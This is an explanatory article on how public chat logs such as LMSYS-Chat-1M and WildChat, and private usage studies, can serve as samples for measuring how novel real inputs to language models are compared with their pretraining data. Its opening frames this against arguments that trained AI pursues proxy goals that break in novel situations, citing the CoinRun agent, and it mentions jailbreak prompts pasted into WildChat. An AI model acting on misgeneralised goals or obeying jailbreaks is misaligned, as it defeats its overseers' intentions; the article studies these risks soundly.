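# Public chat logs and usage studies as samples of how language models are really used

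## What a novelty comparison needs from a sample of real use

Developers train a large language model on a fixed body of text, but people may type anything into it after release. The pretraining corpus is the very large body of text, mostly from the web, on which developers first train a model. The deployment distribution is the full range of inputs a released model receives, each weighted by how often it occurs. Novelty is how far an input differs from the training data, by some stated measure, and a novelty comparison estimates how much novelty there is in the deployment distribution. Nobody outside the companies that run the models can see that whole distribution, so researchers work from samples.

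How much real use differs from training matters to a dispute about the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that training instils stand-ins for the intended goal, and that these stop matching the goal when circumstances change. Their main example is the human taste for sugar, which once led people to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. *IABIED Book Review*, an assessment of the book's arguments, adds an example from the game CoinRun, where an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the end kept running to the end after researchers moved the coin. One reply is that a language model's deployment is much closer to its training than modern life is to the world in which humans evolved. Quintin Pope (2023) makes a different objection in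 *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He argues that ancestral and modern humans each learn afresh from their own surroundings, so they resemble two training runs rather than one system trained in one environment and deployed in another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (November 2025), start from nearly the opposite premise to the first reply. They write that millions of people already use models in situations that never appeared in the training data, yet people rarely if ever catch a model plotting to kill everyone. If most real inputs are in fact familiar, this record is weak evidence about how models behave on unfamiliar ones.

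### The two sides of the comparison

A novelty comparison measures a sample of the deployment distribution against a pretraining corpus. Most commercial developers keep their corpora private, but a few small models come with theirs published in full. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) uses two such families, SmolLM and SmolLM2. It indexes the whole corpus in chunks of 512 tokens (word fragments) and looks up the closest match to each passage the models generate. The same search could be run on users' prompts. The usual measures of novelty are word overlap, how improbable a text is according to a model, and the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar meanings lie close together. All of these measures need actual inputs to score, which the sample of real use supplies.

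A different comparison is between later use and earlier use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) takes training prompts from a public chat log up to a given month and uses later prompts as the test set. This design measures how people's requests change over time, but not how far either set of prompts is from the pretraining corpus. Requests can change from month to month and still closely resemble text already on the web.

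### Who could have entered the sample

The sampling frame is the set of users and conversations from which a sample could have been drawn. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations from the researchers' own free website for trying out and comparing models, so its frame is everyone who came to the site and accepted its terms of use. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations from a free ChatGPT interface on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, so its frame is everyone who used the interface and agreed to share the transcripts. A person who pays for ChatGPT and never visits either site cannot appear in either log.

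Selection bias is the error that arises when those who enter a sample differ from those who do not. A larger sample does not correct it, and random sampling does not either if the source is skewed. For example, a random sample of WildChat is representative only of WildChat, not of language model use in general.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives the clearest measured case. It compares WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a mainstream consumer chatbot, and finds that WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users. Even among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5 per cent of WildChat conversations, compared with 5.1 per cent on Bing Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson think the Hugging Face front end probably accounts for the skew, which is plausible because developers are the people most likely to find it.

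Their own sampling also shows that a lopsided sample does no harm when its sampling rates are known. From the same Bing Copilot traffic, they drew about 1,000 conversations a day to represent the population, and separately about 250 users for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus a group active on 50 or more. The second sample hugely over-represents heavy users, who are rare. But they set the sampling rates and know how common each activity level is, so they can weight the groups back to their true size. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for a public log, such as the chance that a given ChatGPT user ended up in WildChat.

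A comparison between two samples also reflects differences in where the samples came from. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) combines WildChat with ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people chose to share publicly, and cautions that any contrast between them mixes the effects of collection method, geography and model version. People presumably share the chats they find striking, so a collection of shared chats could look more unusual than the traffic it came from.

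Samples also go out of date. On Bing Copilot, the share of simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4 per cent to 49.2 per cent between the first and last ten days of a six-month period in 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute such shifts mainly to new users with different habits, rather than to existing users changing theirs. A log from 2023 therefore leaves out the people who started later.

### Sorting conversations into kinds

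Most studies summarise a sample by sorting it with a taxonomy, a list of categories that researchers either fix in advance or learn from the data. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) used both types to sort private traffic from Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant for office workers. Their fixed list was the 332 categories at one level of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. They built the other list, of user intents, by merging categories suggested by product managers with categories that an automated procedure had learned from WildChat, a public chat log.

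Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) derived their categories from the conversations they studied. Their system, Clio, built at the AI company Anthropic, groups conversations with similar embeddings into clusters, and a model then titles each cluster. In their sample of Claude chats, the largest top-level category was web and mobile application development, with over 10 per cent of conversations.

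Any taxonomy is too coarse for comparing novelty. A request to centre a button and a request to debug an in-house framework that no public website mentions both count as web development. A log could match the deployment distribution in every category and still miss the unusual requests within each one.

### What to count

A share needs a unit, which can be messages, conversations, users or tokens. The choice can change the answer a great deal because use is so uneven. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million users and nearly 4.7 million conversations in the largest version of WildChat, and finds that nearly 95 per cent of the users had only one conversation. Those users account for roughly 2.5 million conversations. The other users, about one in twenty, account for the remaining 2.2 million, so they have little weight in a count by users but nearly half the weight in a count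 by conversations.

Counting tokens gives more weight to long inputs. Zhao and colleagues report that a user's turn averages 296 tokens in WildChat, against 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The standard deviation in WildChat is above 1,600, so far above the average that a small number of very long prompts, perhaps pasted documents or code, must hold much of the text.

Published figures do not always use the unit their labels suggest. Counts and colleagues report shares of user prompts, but their classifier takes one randomly chosen prompt from each conversation, so a conversation of thirty prompts counts the same as a conversation of one. Their O*NET analysis counts conversations, and a conversation that involves four work activities adds a quarter to the count for each activity. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, tracks messages, active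 users and output tokens, the word fragments a model generates. Early-career workers in its data send many more messages than senior ones, so shares of messages are skewed towards what junior staff do. Output tokens are a sensible measure of volume but a poor weight for novelty, because a short, ordinary request can produce a very long answer.

Some logs lack the information needed to count by certain units. *RAW* (2026), which measures how models respond to users in both public logs, notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M, as released, has no user identifiers or timestamps. Researchers therefore can't use it to count by user or by month. WildChat has timestamps and a scrambled form of each internet address, but the address is an imperfect substitute for a user identifier because one person may have several addresses and several people may share one.

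The problem is most severe with templated traffic, where a script produces many near-identical prompts with only a few words changed. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. Removing all near-duplicates left 384,336 conversations. By the definition of the deployment distribution, the template counts every time it appears rather than once, since the model did receive those inputs. But all of them may come from one person's project, and a slightly different sample might have missed that project.

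The right unit depends on whether the comparison is meant to estimate the chance that the next message is unusual, which requires counting messages, or the chance that a given person ever sends an unusual one, which requires counting users. If 1 message in 100 is unusual and someone sends 100 independent messages, the chance that at least one is unusual is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Most regular users can therefore send an unusual message occasionally even when nearly all messages are familiar.

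### The formula

Suppose a measure gives every input a novelty score. Split the traffic into kinds, labelled s, and the average novelty of the whole is

N = Σ π_s n_s

where π_s is the share of traffic that belongs to kind s, n_s is the average novelty within that kind, and the sum runs over all kinds. The shares add up to 1, and they depend on the unit of counting.

In an invented example, requests are of two kinds, and each is scored from 0 (the corpus holds a near copy) to 1 (the corpus holds nothing like it). Everyday questions make up 80 per cent of real traffic and score 0.1 on average. Programming requests make up the other 20 per cent and score 0.4 on average, so N = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. If a public log attracts programmers, so that half its conversations are about programming, it gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. That is over 50 per cent higher than the true figure, although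 every score in the log is correct. The log's figure would be too low if programming were the more familiar kind, and correct if both kinds had the same average score.

Counting messages instead of users also changes N. With the same two scores, if ninety people send 2 everyday questions each and ten programmers send 42 requests each, programmers are 10 per cent of users but send 70 per cent of messages. N is then 0.13 if each user counts equally and 0.31 if each message does.

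If someone else can supply the true shares, it is easy to repair the log's figure: keep its scores, put 80 and 20 per cent in place of 50 and 50, and 0.16 comes back. But this assumes that the programming requests in the log are as novel as programming requests elsewhere. Suppose that programmers at companies, who never use the free site, ask about private code and that programming in real traffic therefore scores 0.6. The true N is then 0.20, and the repaired figure is still 0.16. Writing p_s and m_s for the share and the average novelty found in the log, the whole error of the unrepaired figure is

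Σ (p_s − π_s) n_s + Σ p_s (m_s − n_s)

Better estimates of each kind's share remove the left-hand sum, which comes from the wrong mix of kinds of request, but they cannot reduce the right-hand sum, which comes from unrepresentative requests within each kind. If a kind is missing from the log, it has no score to reweight, so we can only put bounds on N.

N is an average, but the worry about unfamiliar inputs is partly about rare ones. A value of 0.16 could mean that every request is slightly unusual or that a sixth of requests are unlike anything in the corpus. The same formula can measure how common highly unusual requests are if n_s is the fraction of inputs of kind s that score above some cutoff.

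### Text or categories

The available samples supply different parts of the formula. A chat log records the full text of conversations between users and a model. Anyone can score that text for novelty, so a log yields an estimate of n_s for each kind of request it contains. A log also shows what share of requests is of each kind, but those shares are only as reliable as the sampling frame, the pool of conversations from which the log was drawn.

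Public logs are not quite complete, however. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, and *Worth the Wait?* (2026) notes that the public release of the largest WildChat leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. Publication can also affect the measurement, because developers can train on a public log, as Zhao and colleagues did with WildChat, and its prompts will then be more familiar to the model than fresh ones would be.

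A usage study is a provider's published summary of its private traffic, with categories and their shares but no text. It draws on a product's actual customers, so it is the better source for π_s, though each study has gaps. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers and API traffic, the requests that software sends to a model without a chat window. Counts and colleagues excluded educational institutions and data that European rules keep within the EU. Privacy safeguards also remove the rare cases that matter most for novelty. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

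Shares from a usage study can be combined with novelty scores from a chat log only if the same categories apply to both. Tamkin and colleagues partly met this condition by running Clio on the two public logs as well as on Claude traffic; coding made up 15 to 25 per cent of conversations in each. A provider could also score its own private text and publish only the average for each category, which would give its customers n_s without releasing any conversations.

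The table lists the main chat logs and usage studies introduced so far. The Anthropic Economic Index and OpenAI's research on consumer ChatGPT are further usage studies. Codex and SWE-chat are about coding agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a file editor or command line.

| Sample | Period | Size | Text available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | April to August 2023 | 1 million conversations | Yes |
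| WildChat, original release (Zhao and colleagues) | April 2023 to April 2024 | 1.04 million conversations | Yes |
| WildChat-4.8M (*Worth the Wait?*; *Bowling with ChatGPT*) | April 2023 to July 2025 | Nearly 4.7 million conversations | Yes, except those flagged as toxic |
| Bing Copilot (Hicke and Tomlinson) | April to September 2024 | 175,061 conversations sampled by day; 812,650 sampled by user | No |
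| Claude.ai Free and Pro (Tamkin and colleagues) | Published 2024 | 1 million conversations | No |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Counts and colleagues) | June to September 2025; February 2026 | 5.3 million prompts; 175,274 prompts and 105,000 conversations | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, messages sorted by task (Chatterji and colleagues) | October 2025 to March 2026 | 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations | No |

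## LMSYS-Chat-1M: chats from a model-comparison website

LMSYS-Chat-1M was the first large public log of conversations with language models. Zheng and colleagues collected the conversations between April and August 2023 from a website run by LMSYS, a research group whose members are mostly at UC Berkeley. The site hosted a demo of Vicuna, the group's own open chatbot model, and Chatbot Arena, a service for comparing models.

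Visitors could chat with a single model, put the same prompt to two anonymous models that the site picked at random (a "battle"), or choose two models and compare them side by side. The log contains conversations from all three interfaces. Visitors didn't have to register, and accepting the terms of use counted as consent to the release of their conversations. The researchers regularly published a leaderboard of popular models to keep people coming back. Zheng and colleagues describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

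The log contains one million conversations with 25 models, in more than 150 languages, from 210,479 IP addresses. On average, a conversation has 2.0 turns and a prompt has 69.5 tokens. Nearly half of the conversations (490,712) are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model. GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2 together account for 17,123, less than 2 per cent. The log therefore mostly records what people typed into free open models that were weaker than the leading commercial ones, and people with real work to do probably often went elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues argue that the prompts are still valuable because researchers can generate new answers to them with other models. This is true of opening prompts but less so of follow-ups, which respond to the original model's answers.

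Requests also varied by model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in about 3 per cent of conversations with Vicuna-13B, but in 23 per cent of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. A small group of persistent users or a script could have caused that gap, but there is no way to check this from the log.

### Sorting the prompts into twenty topics

Zheng and colleagues drew a random sample of 100,000 English conversations and took out all the user prompts, including follow-ups. They dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536, and computed an embedding for each of the rest. They then grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method in which the researcher fixes the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns each embedding to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the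 embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. This reduces the total squared distance

Σ ‖x_i − c_i‖²

where x_i is the embedding of prompt i and c_i is the centre of its cluster. Zheng and colleagues set k to 20. For each cluster, they gave GPT-4 the 100 prompts closest to the centre and asked it to summarise their common topic.

Five of the twenty clusters were about coding and software, three were about unsafe topics, and two contained many prompts built from the same template. The others covered ordinary uses such as general knowledge, business questions and help with writing. Zheng and colleagues write that the majority of questions were about coding and software, but when Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on the same log, no more than a quarter of conversations were about coding. The first analysis counted English prompts of medium length and the second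 counted whole conversations, but it is still safer to treat coding as the largest group than as more than half of the log. Zheng and colleagues also warn that their chart might not reflect the real-world distribution of topics, and they left removing duplicates to future work.

The procedure is poorly suited to finding unusual requests. K-means puts every prompt in a cluster, however badly it fits, and the label describes only the prompts nearest the centre. At two prompts per conversation, the sample would have had about 200,000 prompts before the length filter, or an average of up to 10,000 per cluster. GPT-4 therefore labelled the clusters from perhaps one or two in every hundred prompts, chosen from the most typical.

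The length filter removes both very short and very long prompts. "What is the capital of France?" has 30 characters, so it is removed along with the greetings. The upper limit of 1,536 characters is roughly 250 words, which excludes most pasted documents and long pieces of code. Short questions are mostly familiar, so removing them makes a sample look more novel than it should. The effect of removing long pastes is less clear. A news article may have an exact copy in the pretraining corpus, but a company's internal code or an unpublished thesis chapter has none. If private text makes up most of the long pastes, removing them makes the sample look less novel than it should. The filter applied only to the topic analysis, so the long prompts are still in the released log, and a novelty study should include them.

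### Prompts written to test a model

People comparing two models may ask different questions than they would if they needed an answer. Such comparisons seem to encourage short, one-off questions. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) announced a separate set of 33,000 conversations in which users had voted for a winner. These average 1.2 turns and 52.3 tokens per prompt, both well below the figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M.

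Many of the questions are puzzles. LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024) gives the example of a riddle about how many ducks there are if two are in front of a duck, two are behind a duck and one is in the middle. Some questions become popular because most models get them wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Arena, the company that now runs the site, published *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* in April 2025. It covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 and found that people commonly ask these questions when a new model comes out. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of prompts unlike any earlier ones fell sharply, and many of the most common prompts were versions of the strawberry question.

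Test prompts can raise or lower measured novelty. A riddle newly invented to trick a model may resemble nothing on the web, so a log with many such riddles will look more novel than everyday use. A famous riddle has many copies online and will score as familiar. Novelty is hardest to measure when someone changes one detail of a famous riddle so that the usual answer is wrong. Word overlap and embedding distance would both place the altered riddle very close to the original, even though the model has to answer a different question.

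The famous questions are probably too rare to affect an average much. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found 205 versions of the strawberry question in a 2025 release of 135,634 votes, or about 0.15 per cent. Greetings are more common. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that many first-time users open with something like "hello", and in Arena's 2024 data 2.1 per cent of prompts were some variation of "hi". Test questions that users make up themselves could affect an average more than either, but they are hard to count because many look like ordinary questions.

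### Scripts and placeholders

Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts produced the prompts in the two templated clusters and submitted them in batches. They kept repeated and low-quality conversations so that the log would reflect what the site received. *RAW* gives examples of one template, which asks the model to say something bad or harmful in a given situation and marks the place for the reply with "[your answer]". The situations include cursing at neighbours and destroying someone's house. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found the "[your answer]" marker in 1.1 per cent of the log's conversations.

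That is enough to distort some measures of novelty but not others. Suppose the rest of the log has an average novelty of 0.16 and every prompt with the marker scores 1, the maximum. The overall average rises only to 0.17. But if the measure is the share of prompts above some high cutoff, and 1 per cent of the rest exceed it, adding the template raises the share to 0.011 + 0.989 × 0.01, or about 2.1 per cent, which doubles the apparent rate of highly unusual requests. A template with a low score would have almost no effect on that rate.

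The clean-up before release left a second artefact: placeholders beginning "NAME_", which Suh and Chang found in 28.2 per cent of conversations. A language model would assign a lower probability to a prompt containing them than to the original. Suh and Chang deleted the placeholders before their own analysis, and a novelty study should do the same or replace them with ordinary names.

### No dates and no users

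The release lacks timestamps and user identifiers, which limits what researchers can do about any of these problems. The log averages nearly five conversations per IP address, but the release does not link conversations to addresses, so researchers cannot tell whether use was spread evenly or a few people sent a large part of the log. They also cannot cap the number of conversations that one person contributes.

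When Arena analysed the 2024 battles, it had user identifiers and found that many duplicates came from one person putting the same prompt to several pairs of models on the same day. Removing these raised the share of unique prompts from 65 to 80 per cent. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, so a repeated prompt could be one person trying again or several people copying a popular question.

As a partial substitute, *RAW* groups prompts with nearly identical embeddings when estimating its margins of error, as if each group came from one source. This accounts for a person or script that repeats itself, but not for a person who sends hundreds of different prompts. Margins of error that treat the log as a million independent observations will therefore be too narrow.

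Without dates, researchers also can't tell whether a burst of similar prompts followed the release of a new model. They can't pick out prompts written after a given corpus was collected either, unless the text mentions a datable event. They can be sure of the order only for corpora that end before the log's five-month window opens in April 2023 or begin after it closes in August. The log also omits the sampling settings, which visitors could adjust to make a model's replies more or less random. This omission affects studies of replies more than studies of prompts.

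### Later releases and the site's traffic now

The researchers turned the site into a company, called LMArena at first and Arena since January 2026. Its main later release of text conversations, from July 2025, contains 135,634 votes on 53 models, collected between April and July of that year, with the conversations attached. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that coding made up 25.8 per cent of recent prompts, compared with 19 per cent of the 1.5 million votes counted in 2024 in *Chatbot Arena*, by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues. The company also classed 37.3 per cent of the recent prompts as "hard", and says that both categories had grown substantially. Some other apparent trends are artefacts. For example, the share of instruction-following prompts fell largely because the company switched to a stricter model for labelling them.

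This release fills one of the gaps in LMSYS-Chat-1M by including session identifiers, which let researchers count a long run of votes once. This is useful because about 30 per cent of votes come after the first in a session, and one session had 118 votes.

Jung and colleagues also used k-means on the 2025 data, with two changes that made the result more informative. They had a model write a short English description of each prompt and clustered the descriptions, so that prompts would group by meaning rather than wording. They also used 400 clusters, which they arranged into broader categories. About 30 per cent of prompts were about programming and AI, so the skew towards developers that Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 was still there two years later.

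The prompts had also changed in other ways. Suh and Chang trained a simple classifier to tell English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M from those in the 2025 release, using only the user's messages, with duplicates and placeholders removed. It was right 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test doesn't show whether this was because two years had passed, because the models had improved, or because the 2025 release contains only battles in which someone voted, while the 2023 log includes ordinary chats with one model. Novelty scores from 2023 may therefore not apply to later users of the same site.

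By Arena's own estimate, about 75 per cent of each day's prompts in the 2024 battles were "fresh", meaning that no prompt from any previous day had an embedding similarity of 0.7 or more. The researchers chose this threshold by inspecting examples. The estimate compares Arena prompts only with earlier Arena prompts, so it doesn't measure how many are unlike the training data. A question can be the first of its kind on the site and still have thousands of close matches on the web. The same analysis found that under 1 per cent of prompts appear in widely used benchmarks, but this is little evidence of how many appear on the web as a whole.

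Other releases cover more specialised uses. *VisionArena* contains 230,000 conversations with models that can process images. *Search Arena* (2025) contains conversations with models that can search the web, from 11,650 users in 136 countries. Its largest topics are technology comparisons (22.0 per cent) and market analysis (12.3 per cent). Questions like these often depend on recent facts that an older corpus can't contain, so their content may be newer than their wording.

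By June 2026 the site had changed greatly since it produced LMSYS-Chat-1M. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks in its new Agent Mode, in which models use tools to carry out longer jobs. Writing code made up 17.5 per cent of these tasks, research and look-ups 10.8 per cent, and planning and brainstorming 10.6 per cent. In about 32 per cent of recent sessions, the final turn had at least 128,000 tokens of input. Much of that input was presumably tool output and the model's own earlier work, so it is not directly comparable with the average prompt of 69.5 tokens in 2023. Still, people were clearly giving models much larger jobs.

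Hardly any of this traffic is public. *$100M in eight months*, a post by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 700 million conversations and over 10 million monthly visitors. The company has said that it shares 20 per cent of its data with model providers, who may train on it. A dataset that Arena released in April 2026 contains its leaderboard history but no conversations. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* still treated the July 2025 set as the latest public release of votes and conversations. The prompts in that set predate Agent Mode by almost a year.

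## WildChat: chats from a free public ChatGPT interface

WildChat has the dates and approximate user identifiers that LMSYS-Chat-1M lacks, and it records conversations with the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, ran two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a service where anyone can host a model demo. One chatbot used GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept two consent screens before chatting. The first release covers conversations from 9 April 2023 to 30 April 2024.

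Zhao and colleagues count 1,039,785 conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, from 204,736 IP addresses. About 76 per cent of the conversations are with GPT-3.5, and 53 per cent of the turns are in English. The most common countries by IP address are the United States (21.6 per cent), Russia (15.6 per cent) and China (10.0 per cent).

Researchers can use the timestamps to find prompts written after a given pretraining corpus was collected and measure how often those prompts resemble or quote older text.

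### Who used the free chatbots

Ai2 acknowledges that the log leans towards developers and other IT workers. Zhao and colleagues add that people shared links to the chatbots on Reddit, which will have brought in a different group of users, of unknown size. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, suggest that a free service with no login may also have attracted people who had low incomes, lived in countries without ChatGPT, or wanted to push the models towards prohibited content. The country figures support the second suggestion, since Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, together account for about a quarter of the total.

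The data also support the third. Automatic classifiers flagged 10.46 per cent of user turns as toxic. Zhao and colleagues found that many users had pasted in the same few jailbreak prompts, which are texts shared online to get around a model's safety rules. Harmful requests therefore need not be novel. A jailbreak that circulates on public forums may well have exact copies in a pretraining corpus, even if very few ordinary users would send it.

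It is harder to say how the promise of publication affected people. Ai2 thinks anonymity encouraged conversations that users would avoid on a site with registration. *Bowling with ChatGPT* raises the opposite worry, that people may behave differently when they know researchers will share their chats (the observer effect). Both could be true, since people with embarrassing requests have a reason to prefer an anonymous site and people with confidential contracts have a reason to avoid one that publishes chats. The missing contracts probably matter more for novelty, because private documents rarely have copies on the web.

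Zhao and colleagues also suspended the GPT-4 chatbot for some months because they lacked the budget. During those months the log contains only people who were content with GPT-3.5 or had no alternative. The model can also affect how people write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to experiment with their phrasing again. Researchers comparing WildChat prompts from different months should therefore compare conversations with the same model.

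The usual public version of the first release leaves out every conversation with a flagged turn, so it is smaller than the version Zhao and colleagues describe. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) starts from this public version and counts 837,989 conversations, so the filter removes about a fifth of the log. That is nearly twice the share of user turns that are flagged, because one flagged turn by the user or the model removes a whole conversation, however long.

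### What people asked for

Zhao and colleagues estimate from a sample of 1,000 conversations that 61.9 per cent of requests were for assisted or creative writing, 13.6 per cent for analysis and 6.7 per cent for coding. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for writing and 1.5 for coding.

Tamkin and colleagues and Hicke and Tomlinson both put coding at about 15 per cent of WildChat or higher, much more than that margin allows. These studies used different categories, and a request to write a program's documentation, for example, could count as either writing or coding. Hicke and Tomlinson also gave equal weight to each user instead of each conversation. The sample of 1,000 is large enough to describe the log as a whole, but the choice of categories and units can easily double a share.

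In the WildChat data before September 2024, Hicke and Tomlinson found that text generation rose from 22.8 to 55.3 per cent of conversations, while simple factual look-ups fell from 32.2 to 16.6 per cent. Zhao and colleagues' shares are therefore averages over a year in which requests were changing quickly.

### Fiction and the heaviest users

Gupta and colleagues show how much a few people can shape one category. They studied the 573,453 English conversations in the first release, including the flagged ones, to find how many contained a request for fiction. They defined fiction broadly, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica.

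The researchers first searched users' prompts for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene". This found 200,334 conversations, or 35 per cent. They then used a word list to set aside conversations unlikely to qualify as requests for fiction, gave a language model the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation, and asked it whether the user had requested fiction. The model found 195,271, or 34 per cent. The totals are close, but the two methods agreed on only about half of the conversations. Searching for "script", for instance, also finds requests for computer code. To check the model, all three researchers labelled the same 300 conversations by hand. When the model labelled something as fiction, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and it found 94 per cent of the fiction in the sample.

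About a third of English conversations in WildChat involve fiction, but the share fell to 7.1 per cent when Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user. The researchers estimate that about 10,000 people asked for fiction, and about 2 per cent of them produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations. Roughly 200 people therefore produced over a quarter of all the English conversations in the log.

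The estimate of 10,000 users comes from IP addresses. The researchers merged addresses in the same state or region that had sent very similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users. They acknowledge that this can count strangers who pasted in the same template as one user.

Many of the heaviest users asked for nearly the same story repeatedly. Gupta and colleagues grouped each user's opening prompts by embedding and calculated a repetition rate:

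repetition rate = 1 − (number of groups) / (number of fiction conversations)

Someone with 100 fiction conversations that fall into 15 groups has a rate of 85 per cent. The average rate was 42 per cent among users with at least two fiction conversations, 69 per cent among the top 2 per cent of those users, and 85 per cent among the ten most prolific. One user had more than 900 conversations over eleven months. Dozens of these conversations were versions of a time-travel story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington, with small changes such as whether her scarf was magical.

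These heavy users can shift an estimate of novelty considerably. Reducing fiction's share from 34 to 7.1 per cent changes the log's average novelty by 0.27 times the difference between the average scores of fiction and everything else. If that difference were 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average would change by about 0.08. The change could be larger, because the one-per-user sample also replaces the heavy users' stories with other people's, which may be more or less novel.

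Whether fiction would score as novel depends on the measure. About half of the fiction conversations are fan fiction, so their characters and settings already appear widely in web text. But the median opening prompt is 103 words, and users often specify unusual combinations of characters and events. An embedding search would probably find close neighbours for most of these prompts, while a search for long runs of identical words would find few matches.

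The toxicity filter affects fiction more than most categories. The classifiers flagged 67,744 fiction conversations, 71 per cent of all the English conversations they flagged. Removing the flagged conversations lowers fiction's share of the English log from 34 to about 27 per cent. Two researchers who both report using "WildChat" could therefore start from quite different mixes of conversations.

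Repetition also occurs outside fiction. Zhu and colleagues analysed 139,535 opening requests from 7,955 users, separating the content of each request from the wording around it, such as "could you please help me with", which can introduce almost any task. They found that people settle on a few such phrasings within their first handful of conversations and then use them for a much wider range of tasks. Because content and wording behave differently, it would be better to score them separately than to score the whole prompt.

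### Two tests of coverage

Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether WildChat covers a wider range of prompts than earlier collections of conversations with chatbots. Their first test used Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset, meaning that they trained it further on those conversations, and then measured how well each copy predicted the text in the other datasets. The measure was the average loss per token,

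L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token in position t, and p is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the earlier ones. A low loss means that the text was easy to predict. If a model trained on dataset A has a low loss on dataset B, then A probably contains much of what is in B. If a model trained on B does badly on A, then A contains material that B lacks.

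For the second test, Zhao and colleagues computed embeddings of user prompts from each dataset and plotted them in two dimensions. WildChat's points covered most of the area occupied by the other datasets, and some areas where the others had few points. They concluded from such comparisons that WildChat has the most diverse prompts of the datasets they examined.

This is good evidence that WildChat is broad compared with other chat datasets, though part of the breadth comes from its languages, since nearly half of its turns are not in English. A model fine-tuned only on English conversations will be worse at predicting Russian ones, even if the Russian users are asking about the same things. The plot also distorts the distances between embeddings, as any two-dimensional picture of them does. Researchers can use it to spot large gaps between datasets, but not to calculate a novelty score.

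Both tests compare one set of conversations with another, rather than WildChat with a pretraining corpus. In the first test, Llama-2 was pretrained on its own corpus before fine-tuning, so the differences between the fine-tuned copies mainly reflect what each dataset added.

The loss before fine-tuning would be more relevant, since it reflects how predictable the prompts are to a model with only its earlier training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* reports a similar measurement for several newer models. It uses perplexity, e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, on some WildChat users lowered its perplexity on other users' messages from 7.27 to 4.01.

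This suggests that WildChat users share habits that the model had not fully learned before. But some of the improvement must come from the format, because the researchers marked the end of each conversation with a token the model had never seen. They also gave the model a summary of what the user wanted, which makes the user's words easier to predict and lowers both figures. A prompt full of typing errors can have a high perplexity even if the question is ordinary, so finding out whether the corpus contains a similar text still requires searching it.

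### WildChat-4.8M and the scripts

Ai2 kept the service running and later released WildChat-4.8M, which extends to the end of July 2025. The full version has 4,743,336 conversations and the public version has 3,199,860, so the toxicity filter removes about a third of this release, compared with a fifth of the first. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, both newer than the models in the first release, account for 90 per cent of the public conversations.

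Much of the added traffic came from scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson noticed huge spikes in the number of conversations per day after September 2024, and traced them to people who were using the free chatbot as if it were an API. To measure this, they called a conversation templated if at least 100 conversations in the dataset began with exactly the same 500 characters. They found 774 templates, which together make up 39 per cent of the public version. The ten largest are:

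| What the template asks for | Conversations | Share of public version |
|---|---|---|
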